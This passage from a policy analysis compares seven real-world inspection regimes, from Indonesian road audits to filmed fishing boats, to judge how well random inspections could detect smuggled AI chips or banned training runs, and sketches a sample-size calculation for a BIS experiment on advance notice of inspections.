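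A 90-day training run would be more like repeated cheating, because it would fill many separate stretches of a computing log. Random re-runs of the logged work could also use the fishery's penalty, making the operator pay for a much larger review if one stretch did not match. The fishery is good evidence that random review can work once inspectors have a secure recording, which chips still lack.

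### Where chips are different

The table compares the seven cases by what evidence was left, whether people could foresee the check, and what a bad result cost them.

| Case | Lasting evidence | Could they foresee the check? | Likely penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian roads | The road itself | Yes | Public embarrassment, rarely prosecution |
| Gujarat factories | None, but pollution tended to continue | The audit, but not the second visit | Lower pay for auditors, closure for the worst factories |
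| US air monitors | Satellite data | Yes, from a public calendar | Costly restrictions for the area |
| Chinese air monitors | Satellite data | Officials often controlled the readings | Damage to officials' careers |
| Foreign drug factories | Records and samples, if staff keep them | Usually, for many years | Loss of access to the US market |
| US medicine tracking | Sales records | Yes, for routine checks | Seizure of the package and an investigation |
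| British Columbia boats | Film of every haul | The filming, but not the review | Full review at the owner's expense |

Factories, pharmacies and fishing boats cannot easily change their name and move, so the results from Gujarat apply well to established cloud companies and their auditors, but less well to short-lived shell companies. The village heads in Olken's study also responded most when they faced re-election, and a smuggler abroad may have nothing comparable at stake.

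A partial reduction is also less useful for some chip violations than for missing road funds. Olken's audits reduced missing money by about 30%, which is a good result for a road programme. If chip inspections reduced smuggling by the same proportion, the amount smuggled would fall from 660,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate, to about 460,000, which is still enough for several very large AI clusters. If a treaty banned a particular training run, cutting the chance of that run by 30% would be a poor result.

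BIS could run an experiment to find out how chip owners respond to advance notice of an inspection. It could choose a random group of little-known owners, tell half of them that inspectors will definitely come within a year, and then inspect both halves. Suppose 10% of the uninformed owners were missing chips, compared with 5% of the informed owners. BIS would need about 430 owners in each half for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At 45 visits per officer per year, the inspections would take about 19 officers a year. With only 200 visits, BIS could reliably detect only a much larger effect, such as a fall from 20% to 7%.
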